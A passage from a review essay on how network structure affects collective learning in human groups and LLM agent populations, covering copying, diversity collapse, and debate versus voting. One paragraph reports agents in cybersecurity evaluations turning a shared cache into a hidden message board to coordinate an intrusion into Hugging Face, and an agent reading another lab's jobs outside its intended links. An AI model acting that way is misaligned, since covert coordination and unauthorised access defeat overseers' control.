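On Mason and Watts's map, a participant on a low peak can go anywhere in the next round. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) used a task that does not allow this. In each trial, a participant combined three ingredients into a virtual remedy against a virus and saw how well it worked. Participants started with six ingredients, and two of the 56 possible combinations produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1, each of which opened a separate line of further discoveries. A group needed both A3 and B3 to get beyond the third level, so it had to pursue both lines and then combine them.

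Derex and Boyd let every member of some six-person groups see all the others' remedies after each trial. They divided other groups into three pairs, whose members saw only each other's remedies. From trial 36 of 72, individual members occasionally visited another pair. Half of the fully connected groups found A3 and a third found B3, but none found both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both, and all seven then made a fourth-level discovery.

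Participants in both conditions learned readily from success, adopting a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. In a fully connected group, this brought everyone onto the same line, and the first steps on the other line then looked like a waste of time because their remedies were worse. Such groups reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and made no further progress in the second half. The partly connected groups were behind early on but overtook them after the visits began.

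Separation lets a group follow two lines but doesn't guarantee it. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same line. If each pair chose between A and B at random, this would happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve. In the other two, pairs started on different lines, but some members abandoned theirs after seeing a better remedy from the other line during a visit, which reduced the diversity that made visits useful.

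Derex and Boyd argue that their task is closer to the history of technology, where inventions depend on earlier ones, while Mason and Watts's map may suit some optimisation problems. Brackbill and Centola (2020) made a similar choice when they designed the data science competition in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. Participants could explore only by making small changes to their current solution, but they could copy a completely different one from somebody else. Brackbill and Centola consider this realistic wherever exploring requires a substantial investment. If jumping to an untested option requires that kind of investment, copying is almost the only way to make a large move, and a group loses more when all its members copy the same solution.

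Derex and Boyd's experiment changed the timing of contact as well as the number of links. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) concentrated on timing and found that intermittent communication can produce better results than constant communication, because people explore independently during the breaks. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that connectivity can have opposite effects on two parts of a problem. The experiment varied the structure of 16-person networks in which members looked for information and proposed theories to explain it. In highly clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories, which a single measure of diversity would not have shown.

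### Which solution do people copy?

Barkoczi and Galesic showed that changing the copying rule can reverse the effect of the network on the same problem. They simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds on a lattice, a complete graph and the eight networks of Mason and Watts. Each agent looked at the solutions of three or nine of its contacts. Under the "best member" rule, the agent considered the solution with the highest payoff, and under the conformity rule, the most common one. It adopted that solution only if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one digit of its current solution. This conformity rule is weaker than accepting an answer just because most others hold it.

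With the best-member rule, networks that spread solutions slowly did better on rugged landscapes, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. With the conformity rule, networks that spread them quickly did better, as in the experiment on people. Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on the kind of map that Mason and Watts used. Copying the best solution makes a group converge quickly, and a slow network gives it more time to explore. Under the conformity rule, new solutions are rare at first, so they seldom spread at once, and many agents keep exploring because the most common solution is no better than their own. The group therefore explores enough, and a fast network helps it use what it finds.

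Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared. This fits the conformity rule, although Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which strategies the participants used. The conformity explanation doesn't rule out Derex and Boyd's. In their experiment, participants learned from successful individuals, and a bad choice was hard to reverse. Both conditions favour less connected groups, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

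On every network, agents who followed the most common solution among three contacts did better on complex problems than agents who followed the best solution among three. Under either rule, agents who looked at nine contacts did worse than those who looked at three. A group's designer may therefore gain more by changing how members use the answers they see than by rearranging the links between them.

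*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents who can copy a colleague's solution or work together, using their different perspectives to find solutions that neither would find alone. Groups that only copy often do worse in this model than the same agents working independently. Networks that spread solutions slowly are better when agents mostly copy, and highly connected networks are better when they mostly collaborate. In one set of its simulations, groups collaborated for the first few of ten rounds and copied for the rest. A single round of collaboration was enough for a fully connected group to do better than a group arranged in a line, both in its best member's payoff and in the average payoff. The agents had already explored by the time they started copying, and one round of copying in a fully connected group gives everyone the best solution found.

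### Sixteen copies of one model

He and colleagues repeated the Mason–Watts experiment with language models, using the same eight networks and 15 rounds per game. Each group consisted of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Each map was a grid of 101 by 101 cells with payoffs from 0 to 100. In every round, a program showed each copy all of its own past choices and payoffs and those of its three neighbours, then asked it to choose one cell. Each copy was instructed to maximise its own total payoff. There were 20 maps at each of three difficulty levels, and each map was played on all eight networks, for a total of 480 games.

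In the first round, when the agents had no information, 7,677 of their 7,680 choices were the exact centre of the grid. The centre is a sensible place for a single searcher to start, but when 16 agents all start there, the group learns one payoff instead of 16 and then needs several rounds to spread out. The model evidently gave that cell almost all the probability, so sampling produced hardly any variation. He and colleagues suggest that the model's choice doesn't take into account where the other agents will start, but they can't rule out a simple bias toward midpoints.

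They then added one sentence to the first-round prompt, asking for a cell chosen uniformly at random. This raised the average payoff over the game by 9.44 points. Changing the network made less than a third as much difference. With random first choices, each additional link of average path length lowered the payoff by 1.37 points, a difference of about 2.3 points between the fastest and slowest networks. Without the added sentence, the estimate was 0.41 points per link, too small to distinguish from zero.

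Random first choices may also have made the network matter more, as He and colleagues suggest, but the evidence for this is weaker. The two estimates differ by 0.96, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 based on averages over each network and difficulty level, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors.

For comparison, He and colleagues ran groups that used Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method. It fits a statistical surface to all the payoffs an agent has seen, including its neighbours', and chooses the cell with the best combination of predicted payoff and uncertainty. They also used Mason and Watts's data on people, who searched different maps, so only the direction of the network effect in people can be compared with that in the other groups.

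| Searchers | Change in payoff per additional link of average path length | Choices within 3 cells of a neighbour's previous choice | Correlation between an individual's copying and payoff | Average distance between choices in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, default prompt | −0.41 (not significant) | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 cells |
| gpt-oss-120b, random first choice | −1.37 | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 cells |
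| Bayesian optimisation, two versions | −0.99 and −1.26 | 74% and 75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 cells |
| People | −4.65 | 54% | 0.69 | 10 cells |

The copying rate can overstate imitation because it counts an agent as copying whenever its choice is close to any neighbour's previous choice. Agents that have found the same peak and stay there therefore all count as copying one another. This is probably why Bayesian optimisation scores about 75% although it has no rule for imitation. The correlation between copying and payoff is more informative. The Bayesian agents that copied most also earned most, but the relation was much weaker for the models, which suggests that they often moved towards their neighbours whether or not the neighbours were doing well.

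Path length had no detectable effect on the last-round payoff for any of the artificial agents. By then they were all searching the same small area, where a neighbour's results add little to an agent's own. Agents reached that area earlier when paths were shorter, which raised their total payoff over the game, but in a longer game this gain would have been a smaller share of the total. The area was often the wrong one. Groups with the default prompt found a payoff of at least 99 in only 25% to 54% of games, depending on the difficulty, and random first choices raised this to between 62% and 76%. Bayesian optimisation found such a payoff in more than 90% of games, so the agents received enough information to search much better than they did.

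Longer paths gave no advantage on harder maps either. On the hardest maps, which had eight secondary peaks, the effect of path length did not differ reliably from its effect on maps with a single main peak. This goes against Lazer and Friedman's prediction, but the test was limited. As on the original map, an agent could choose any cell at any time, and Derex and Boyd attribute Mason and Watts's result to this freedom. Each agent again had exactly three links, so the density was 0.2 in every game. The experiment therefore can't show whether sixteen models would do better if they saw one neighbour or all fifteen, or if they searched alone. He and colleagues also warn that the starting point and the copying may be specific to this model, prompt and reasoning setting.

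### Models that choose whom to learn from

The agents in the study by He and colleagues received their neighbours' results every round at no cost. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) made looking at others a choice that an agent has to pay for, and compared populations that had this option with populations that didn't.

The first task was a bandit, a set of options whose average payoffs an agent can learn only by trying them. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. In each round an agent had 4,096 tokens for all its reasoning, and could use some of them to observe a peer's last choice and payoff before choosing. A hand-written learning rule, which favours options it has tried less often, earned about 0.26 more per round when it could also learn from peers, so information from peers could improve results on this task.

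Access to peers affected the three language models differently. Over the 100 rounds, it changed the total reward by 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4% for Ministral-3-14B, and lowered it by about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B, which also earned only about half as much per token. In 93% of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better on average than the best one it had found itself. Each agent made a reasonable choice by copying, as in the three-digit example above, but the population as a whole tried far fewer options, and too few agents were left to find anything better. Some agents also ran out of tokens while deliberating about whom to observe. Those running Qwen completed a choice in 81% of rounds when they could observe peers and in 98% when they could not.

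Jha and colleagues tried to fix both faults. In one condition they reserved half the tokens for making the choice, and in another they blocked observation in a random 15% of cases and forced the agent to try something new. Each change fixed the fault it was aimed at, but neither made the social populations reliably better than solo populations under the same rule. Too little exploration is therefore only part of the explanation. The models also seem poor at weighing what they learn from others against what they have found themselves.

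In the second task, five agents wrote and revised "skill files", instructions that a model reads before it attempts a problem. An agent could revise one of its own files or copy one from a peer. The problems came from a benchmark that tests whether an answer meets several explicit constraints at once. After 49 rounds, and at equal token use, populations with access to peers were more accurate than populations of solo agents by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.85, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Copying reduced the tokens GPT-OSS-120B used for learning by about a third, partly because a copied file comes with a score, while a newly revised one needs testing.

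The agents built on only a few of one another's files. Jha and colleagues traced each file in use at the end back to the first revision it came from. In solo populations of GPT-OSS-120B, the five files went back to 4.8 different first revisions on average. With access to peers, they all went back to one, so the five agents were improving what was originally a single idea. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the numbers were 5 in solo populations and 2.3 with access to peers. Convergence on one line of descent is harmless if that line is the best available, and there is no sign in the final accuracies that it was worse than the alternatives.

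The timing of contact made a clearer difference. Jha and colleagues gave every agent four observations, either all within the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. With spread-out observations, GLM-5.3-Flash finished 2.4 points higher than with early ones and 3 points higher than when it worked alone. GPT-OSS-120B's scores changed in the same direction, but not significantly. When all the observations came early, about a fifth of the copied files were still the starting file, compared with 4% when they were spread out. Peers have more to offer once they have had time to work alone, as the pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment did when the visits began.

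### Generating ideas and running research

In some searches, an agent can't immediately tell how good a solution is. A group looking for research ideas, for example, may not learn for years which one was best, so it needs a varied set to choose from. Studies of human brainstorming have found that people produce more ideas separately than in a group, partly because they can't think of their own while listening to others. What models read from one another also influences what they write, though they don't have to listen in the way people do.

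In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents, mostly running DeepSeek-V3, discuss 20 topics and write research proposals. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals from separate discussions. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set effectively contains. Ten copies of one proposal would score 1. Human experts who compared sets of proposals agreed with the score 87% of the time.

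Adding agents only slightly increased the number of distinct ideas. Chen and colleagues report the score per agent, which fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Multiplied by group size, these scores come to about 3.1 and 3.3 distinct ideas, so more than doubling the group added only around 6%.

They also compared an ordinary group discussion with two arrangements that restrict contact. In one, taken from the nominal group technique for human committees, agents write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. These groups began with the most diverse ideas. In the other, agents first talk in subgroups. Diversity in these groups rose midway through the discussion, and agents kept criticising one another's proposals in the second half, when criticism had become rarer in the ordinary discussion. The ranking of the arrangements was the same with GPT-5.1, although its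 ideas stayed in a narrow range under all of them. With o1-mini, subgroups seemed to reduce diversity, but the agents' assigned roles also differed, so the cause is unclear.

The agents' roles also had a large effect. Groups of agents playing junior researchers reached a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with only 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality, 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3, the same model that wrote most of them. More varied proposals are useful if the best of them is better, or if someone can identify the good ones. Chen and colleagues measured neither, so their results show how to keep proposals varied but not whether a group ends up with a better one.

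Much larger groups of agents now do research. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about the same size, organised into labs that compete for computing time. It cites Zollman's result as a reason to treat communication as a design decision. The labs present their work at periodic conferences, so that they can test different approaches before everyone learns which is ahead.

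This population has found, among other results, a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computation. Several labs that had never communicated tested the underlying claim, and they did not all reach the same answer. If they had read one another's drafts, the disagreement might never have appeared. It is still unknown whether periodic conferences work better than constant contact, because Asaria and colleagues have not varied the schedule or compared their society with other ways of organising agents at equal cost. In the nearest comparison they cite, which is much smaller, 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget. That comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of communication.

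In such systems the designer may not fully control who communicates with whom. Asaria and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. Something similar happened on a small scale in their own society, when an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The results therefore passed between two labs that had no link in the intended network.

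## What does a round of debate do to the answers of language models?

A sparse network helps Zollman's scientists by keeping trials of the better method going. The agents in an ordinary multi-agent debate get no new evidence between rounds, so if a sparse network helps them, it must do so in another way.

### What missing links can protect

Models can lose a line of reasoning during a debate. Each prompt contains only the latest responses, so a solution that no model repeats disappears, and the models go on comparing versions of the solutions that remain. Models that drop the right answer still have all the evidence they started with, because the question stays the same, and any of them may work out the right answer again in the next round.

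A response is also weaker evidence than an experimental result. Trials by two researchers are separate pieces of evidence no matter who hears about them, but responses from two models that have read each other's answers may amount to only one. In a debate without new observations, sparse links can therefore protect only the independence of the answers, which a final vote relies on, and the variety of the reasoning behind them.

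If agents can run code, search the web or do experiments between rounds, their beliefs can again affect what evidence they gather, as in the models of science. Suppose five agents are debugging a software fault that lies in the cache. Once they all suspect the database, they will all test it, and none will check the cache. Sparse links might keep one of them working on the cache for longer. But a single test often settles a question like this, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that the network stops mattering when each batch of evidence is very informative. Zollman's argument should apply best to agents whose experiments are noisy and expensive, such as training runs whose results vary about as much by chance as between methods.

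### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model a debate without new observations. Each agent has a positive number, or count, for every possible answer. These counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution of Zollman's 2010 model to more than two options. If agent i's counts add up to Sᵢ, its belief in the right answer, pᵢ, is the count for that answer divided by Sᵢ. The agent samples its answer, and pᵢ is also the probability that this answer is right. In each round, the agent looks at nᵢ answers, which are its own last answer and those of its neighbours, and adds 1 to the matching count for each. If an agent has counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and then sees the right answer three times and the wrong one twice, its counts become 6 and 4.

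The expected update follows in two steps. Each agent j gives the right answer with probability pⱼ, so the expected number of right answers that agent i sees is the sum of these probabilities, or nᵢ times their average, mᵢ. Adding this to the existing count and dividing by the new total gives

expected new pᵢ = (Sᵢpᵢ + nᵢmᵢ) / (Sᵢ + nᵢ) = pᵢ + (mᵢ − pᵢ) × nᵢ / (Sᵢ + nᵢ).

On average, the agent's belief moves towards the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. If the belief already equals that average, its expected change is zero. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it equals this average in every round. Identical agents in a fully connected group meet this condition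 because they all see the same answers and so continue to share one belief. Agents that never communicate also meet it.

On a ring, the condition can fail for individual agents. In an example from Choi and colleagues, four agents each start with a count of 1 for the right answer out of a total of 2, and only the first happens to answer correctly. After the update, the first agent and its two neighbours have a belief of 0.4, and the agent opposite has 0.2. By the formula above, the opposite agent's belief should then rise to 0.25 on average, while the beliefs of the first agent's two neighbours should each fall to 0.375. The group's mean stays at 0.35.

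The mean stays the same because the network is regular, meaning that every agent has the same number of links. If all the totals equal S and every agent reads n answers, each answer also has exactly n readers. Summing the update over the group gives

sum of expected new beliefs = (S × sum of beliefs + n × sum of beliefs) / (S + n) = sum of beliefs.

The density cancels out of the algebra. Choi and colleagues state this result for fully connected groups, but it requires only equal totals and equal numbers of links, so it also holds for a ring.

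On an irregular network, well-connected agents have more influence on the group's average belief. In a star of five agents, each with an initial total of 2, the hub's initial belief contributes 29% of the group's expected mean after one round and each other agent's contributes 18%, instead of 20% each. If the agents are different models, the group's expected accuracy therefore rises when the hub is more accurate than the others and falls when it is less accurate. If they are copies with the same initial belief, their expected accuracy stays the same on any network, because every update is a weighted average with weights fixed in advance. In this model of debate, links between copies can therefore only make the copies more alike.

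### What copying does to a vote

When agents' answers become more alike, the accuracy of the group's majority vote can change even if the average agent's accuracy does not. Suppose that five agents answer a question with two options, and each is independently right with probability 0.6. The majority is right 68.3% of the time. Now suppose that before the vote, the agents copy one another at random until they all agree. Each of the five original answers is equally likely to win, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, a drop of 8.3 percentage points, while the average agent's accuracy stays at 60%.

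If each agent is right with probability 0.4, a majority vote of the independent agents is right 31.7% of the time, and the copying group is right 40% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer the agents tend to give, and neutral copying removes that amplification. Copying therefore lowers accuracy on questions the models usually get right and raises it on questions they usually get wrong.

Conformity, by contrast, can raise each agent's accuracy without making the group's majority answer more accurate. If all five agents adopt the majority's answer after the first round, each is then right 68.3% of the time instead of 60%, but a majority vote on their first answers would have been right just as often.

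Real debates seem to fall between neutral copying and pure conformity. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, running debates among three copies of the same model. In a control condition called reflection, the same agents reconsidered their answers for as many rounds without seeing one another's. When a debate began with a 2–1 split and ended in unanimity, the initial majority's answer won in 73% to 83% of cases. It would win in two thirds of cases under neutral copying and in all of them under pure conformity.

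To measure the loss of independence, Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. With no correlation the result is 3, and if the agents are always right or wrong together it is 1. On questions where the first answers differed, debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, and reflecting agents 1.70 to 2.10. In the main runs of three rounds, debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Yet the final vote was about one point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models, and not measurably different for the third. With so little independence left, neutral copying should have made the vote worse on questions the models usually get right, so something must have worked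 in favour of the right answers.

### Do right answers spread more easily than wrong ones?

Choi and colleagues checked their theorem by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds. Accuracy was nearly flat on most benchmarks, and they think this is why voting accounts for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 0.494 to 0.405, while Llama-3.1-8B's on arithmetic rose from 0.634 to 0.698 between the first round and the second. A flat average is also weak evidence for the theorem, which applies to each question separately, because gains on some questions may cancel losses on others.

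Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested neutrality more directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They took 1,040 questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and asked each agent again under three conditions: with no information from its peers, with their answers only, and with their answers and reasoning. Even with no information from peers, 37% of the answers changed, so a changed answer is poor evidence of influence. Individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after reflection alone, to 44.5% with the peers' answers, and to 45.9% with their answers and reasoning. On these questions, peer influence therefore moved agents towards correct answers on average.

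The pattern of changes suggests that this push did not come mainly from better arguments. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support among their peers. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33% of those that could switch to a right answer did so, and 24% of those that had begun with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Showing the reasoning as well raised these figures to 40% and 32%, so it made agents easier to persuade in both directions but hardly changed the gap. In 487 cases, an agent changed to a peer's answer only when it saw the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

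Accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers, GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% if none was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. In the model of Choi and colleagues, each additional right neighbour raises an agent's belief by the same amount, but GPT-4o responded weakly to a single right peer and strongly once at least half of them were right.

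The individual gains did not make the majority vote more accurate. Across all 4,900 questions, its accuracy was 77.35% both after reflection and after debate with full reasoning, although debate used 57% more tokens. Compared with reflection, debate corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong.

A larger set of debates shows a clear improvement over the initial vote. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates among three copies of a model, using 14 model configurations. The agents had no tools and received no new evidence. Compared with keeping the initial majority's answer, debate produced 804 corrections and 251 collapses, in which a right majority became a wrong one, for a net gain of about 8% of all the debates. Some of this gain may come from giving the models more time to think, since the comparison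 is with their first answers and not with answers they had reflected on. In a follow-up with reasoning models, however, agents that revised privately ended with fewer right answers than agents that debated.

The direction of change also depends on the model. Li, Liu and Yuen found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama's debates lost 8.5% of initially correct majorities, compared with 2.2% for Sonnet's. A model's revision rate alone therefore does little to predict whether debate will help it.

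Batra and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final answer shifted the reader's preference more than twice as far as the answer alone. In all three models, a peer's response had more influence when the researchers relabelled it as the reader's own earlier response, without changing its wording. They also made readers answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Among debate responses that changed the reader's answer, 49% to 65%, depending on the model, had already settled on the new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% in reflection. A model may evaluate an argument while reading it, so the change wasn't necessarily thoughtless, but the explanation the model writes afterwards is often not how it reached its new answer.

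Models also have leanings that persist through a debate. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, asked three agents connected in a ring to diagnose ten cases. An agent's confidence in the right diagnosis often rose above the highest initial value in the group, which could not happen if agents only averaged their beliefs. For Llama-3.1-70B, a mathematical model in which each agent is also pulled towards a fixed belief of its own explained 44% of the variation in runs it had not been fitted to, while simple averaging explained about 5%. For gpt-oss-20b, it predicted worse than averaging did. Such a pull breaks neutrality, but it improves the answers only if the fixed belief is more accurate than the initial one.

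On questions of opinion, models may rarely change their answers even when they openly disagree with one another. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees that included GPT-5.6 models discuss 50 political and social questions. Telling them to be hostile instead of friendly cut the share of replies expressing strong agreement from at least 71% to at most 19%. But in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a member chose the same option at the end as at the start. Designers who want rival answers in a debate therefore can't rely on an argumentative tone to produce them.

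### When should debate beat a vote?

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate is more accurate than an initial majority vote under certain assumptions. Their agents don't simply count answers. Each response is evidence about a latent concept, meaning the right way to understand the task. In the problem of Henry's bike ride, one concept places the second stop 15 miles before the end, and a mistaken one places it at the end. An agent that reads the others' responses updates its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule:

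belief in a concept ∝ prior belief × P(question | concept) × product of P(response | concept) over all responses.

A good solution can therefore shift an agent's belief more than a bad one. Suppose an agent begins undecided between the two concepts and reads one right solution and two wrong ones. If each wrong solution is three times as probable under the mistaken concept as under the true one, and the right solution is twenty times as probable under the true concept, the odds become 20 to 9 in favour of the truth. If the right solution is only three times as probable under the true concept, the odds are 3 to 1 against the truth. The right solution therefore persuades the agent only if it is recognisably better than the wrong ones.

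The proof needs five main assumptions, some more realistic than others. It assumes that every concept has some prior probability, which is harmless for models that sample their answers. It also assumes that the true concept makes the right answer more likely than any false concept does, and that it makes the question itself more likely. These last two assumptions suit arithmetic better than ambiguous questions, as Hu and colleagues partly concede.

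The fourth is that at least one initial response reflects the true concept. This is often untrue. In the study by Hao and colleagues, every question had produced disagreement, yet 49% of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it on reflection had no peer with the right answer.

The fifth assumption is that responses are independent given the concept. Hu and colleagues consider this reasonable when agents respond in parallel, but acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases would violate it. Copies of one model share their biases from the start, and from the second round on they have also read the same responses. An agent that multiplies the probabilities as if the responses were independent counts the same mistake several times.

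The experiments accompanying the proof also suggest that the assumptions hold only sometimes. Groups of seven copies of a model judged answers or solved problems in 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Debate was more accurate than the initial vote in 15 combinations and less accurate in six. It raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar, a test of judging how well answers follow instructions, but lowered it from 81.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench. On JudgeBench, a test for model judges, the seven copies in most groups were either all right or all wrong by the second round.

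Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile the two theories by applying them to different situations. Debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric, and corrective when there is an asymmetry such as a correct initial response. They propose that one agent should lead and consult others only when it is uncertain. This breaks the symmetry, which removes the guarantee of neutrality but doesn't determine whether answers improve or worsen. They get a positive effect by assuming that consulting makes the leader more likely to be right when there is a correct response, and does no harm when there isn't one. The underlying disagreement between the theories is about whether models can tell a right response from a wrong one.

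### Training models to criticise

If models are poor at this, developers may be able to train them to do it better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a private critique to the model of Choi and colleagues. After reading the responses, an agent adds its neighbours' answers to its counts, with weight w, and also distributes m counts of its own according to its critique. The advantage of the critique, δ, is the expected number of these m counts that go to the right answer, minus m × p, the number that would go there if the critique merely repeated the agent's present belief. If the agent's belief equals the average of those it reads, then

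expected change in p = δ / (S + m + wn).

With better critique, a round of debate therefore raises the expected accuracy of the answers instead of leaving it unchanged. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that weighting answers by confidence can have the same effect if more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

The gain per round is small. Suppose an agent has p = 0.6, S = 5 and m = w = 1, and its critique adds 0.8 of a count to the right answer, so δ = 0.2. If it reads five answers, its belief rises by 0.018 on average in the first round. In the next round S has grown to 11, so the same advantage adds only 0.012. With a constant advantage, the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the answers become more correlated and voting becomes less effective. Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason debates often improve early and then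 get worse.

In this version of the model, density affects the gain. If the same agent reads three answers, as on a ring, its first gain is 0.022 instead of 0.018, because its own critique makes up more of what it adds. This assumes that the critique is equally good in both cases, but a real model might criticise better after seeing more alternatives.

To train the skill, Liu and colleagues had a model sample several solutions to a mathematics problem, then showed it two of them and asked for a final answer. They rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, both in the first solutions and in those written after reading the pair. In one version, the pair contained the two most common answers in random order, so that the model couldn't succeed by learning to pick the first. The three models they trained, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, did better in debates than models trained the same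 way without the pairs. They also became better at solving problems alone, so a higher score after debate may partly reflect better first answers. The method needs training problems whose answers a program can check, and it is uncertain how far the skill carries over to questions that can't be checked this way.

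## Is it better for the models not to communicate at all?

Self-consistency and voting ensembles have no links, so they keep all their initial variety until the vote. No model can abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one because of what the others wrote. Whether a developer loses anything by cutting every link depends on how the missed corrections compare with the avoided errors, and on what else the same number of model calls could achieve.

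Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency in 2022, a year before multi-agent debate. It samples many chains of reasoning from a model and takes a vote over their answers, where the usual practice had been to write out a single chain. Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026). Since a debate usually ends in a vote too, it can beat a single answer even if the discussion contributes nothing, so the informative comparison is with a vote among models that never communicated.

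### Voting and debate on the same questions

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on the first answers, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They tried nine versions of debate, varying the number of rounds and who saw whose answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best version of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote was more accurate even though it used only five answers per question, while a fully connected debate needed five more for every round.

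Qwen's deficit comes entirely from one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the best debate 76%, below a single copy's 81%. Over the other six benchmarks, the same debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's deficit is more general, since the vote beat its best debate on six of the seven benchmarks. Debate won some individual comparisons. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions and the vote 82.4%. But with a different set of roles on GSM8K, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%.

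Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting, using the same number of calls for each. They tested 23 open models on 100 questions from each of four tasks. In each debate, three copies of a model answered in each of three rounds, giving nine answers. The vote was taken over nine independent answers. On average, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The only clear difference between debate and the vote was on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the agents read one another's answers.

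The discussions helped somewhat, with agents changing from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% in the second round and then stayed flat through the fifth. But a developer who skips the discussion can use the same number of model calls to collect more independent answers, which improved the vote as much as discussion did. So a debate can improve on its initial vote, as many of those recorded by Li, Liu and Yuen did, and still be no more useful than collecting independent answers with the same calls.

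A technical fault initially made debate look worse in this experiment. Some models write very long chains of reasoning, and their debates filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. This left no room for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the empty responses as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed by 1.8 points at first, and by less than 0.1 after Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a larger window. The same fault may have affected other experiments in which debate was reported to fail.

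Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, treat the limited window as a cost of communication. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes up q, fixed instructions take up c, and each message from the other n − 1 agents takes up m, then an agent has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 200, and each message takes 300. An agent in a fully connected group of five then has 600 tokens for reasoning, and an agent that reads nothing has 1,800. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods in 980 combinations of window and group size, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was largest with small windows and nearly disappeared with large ones, so the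 result mostly measures the price of reading. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues that found the opposite order when each agent had a context of its own.

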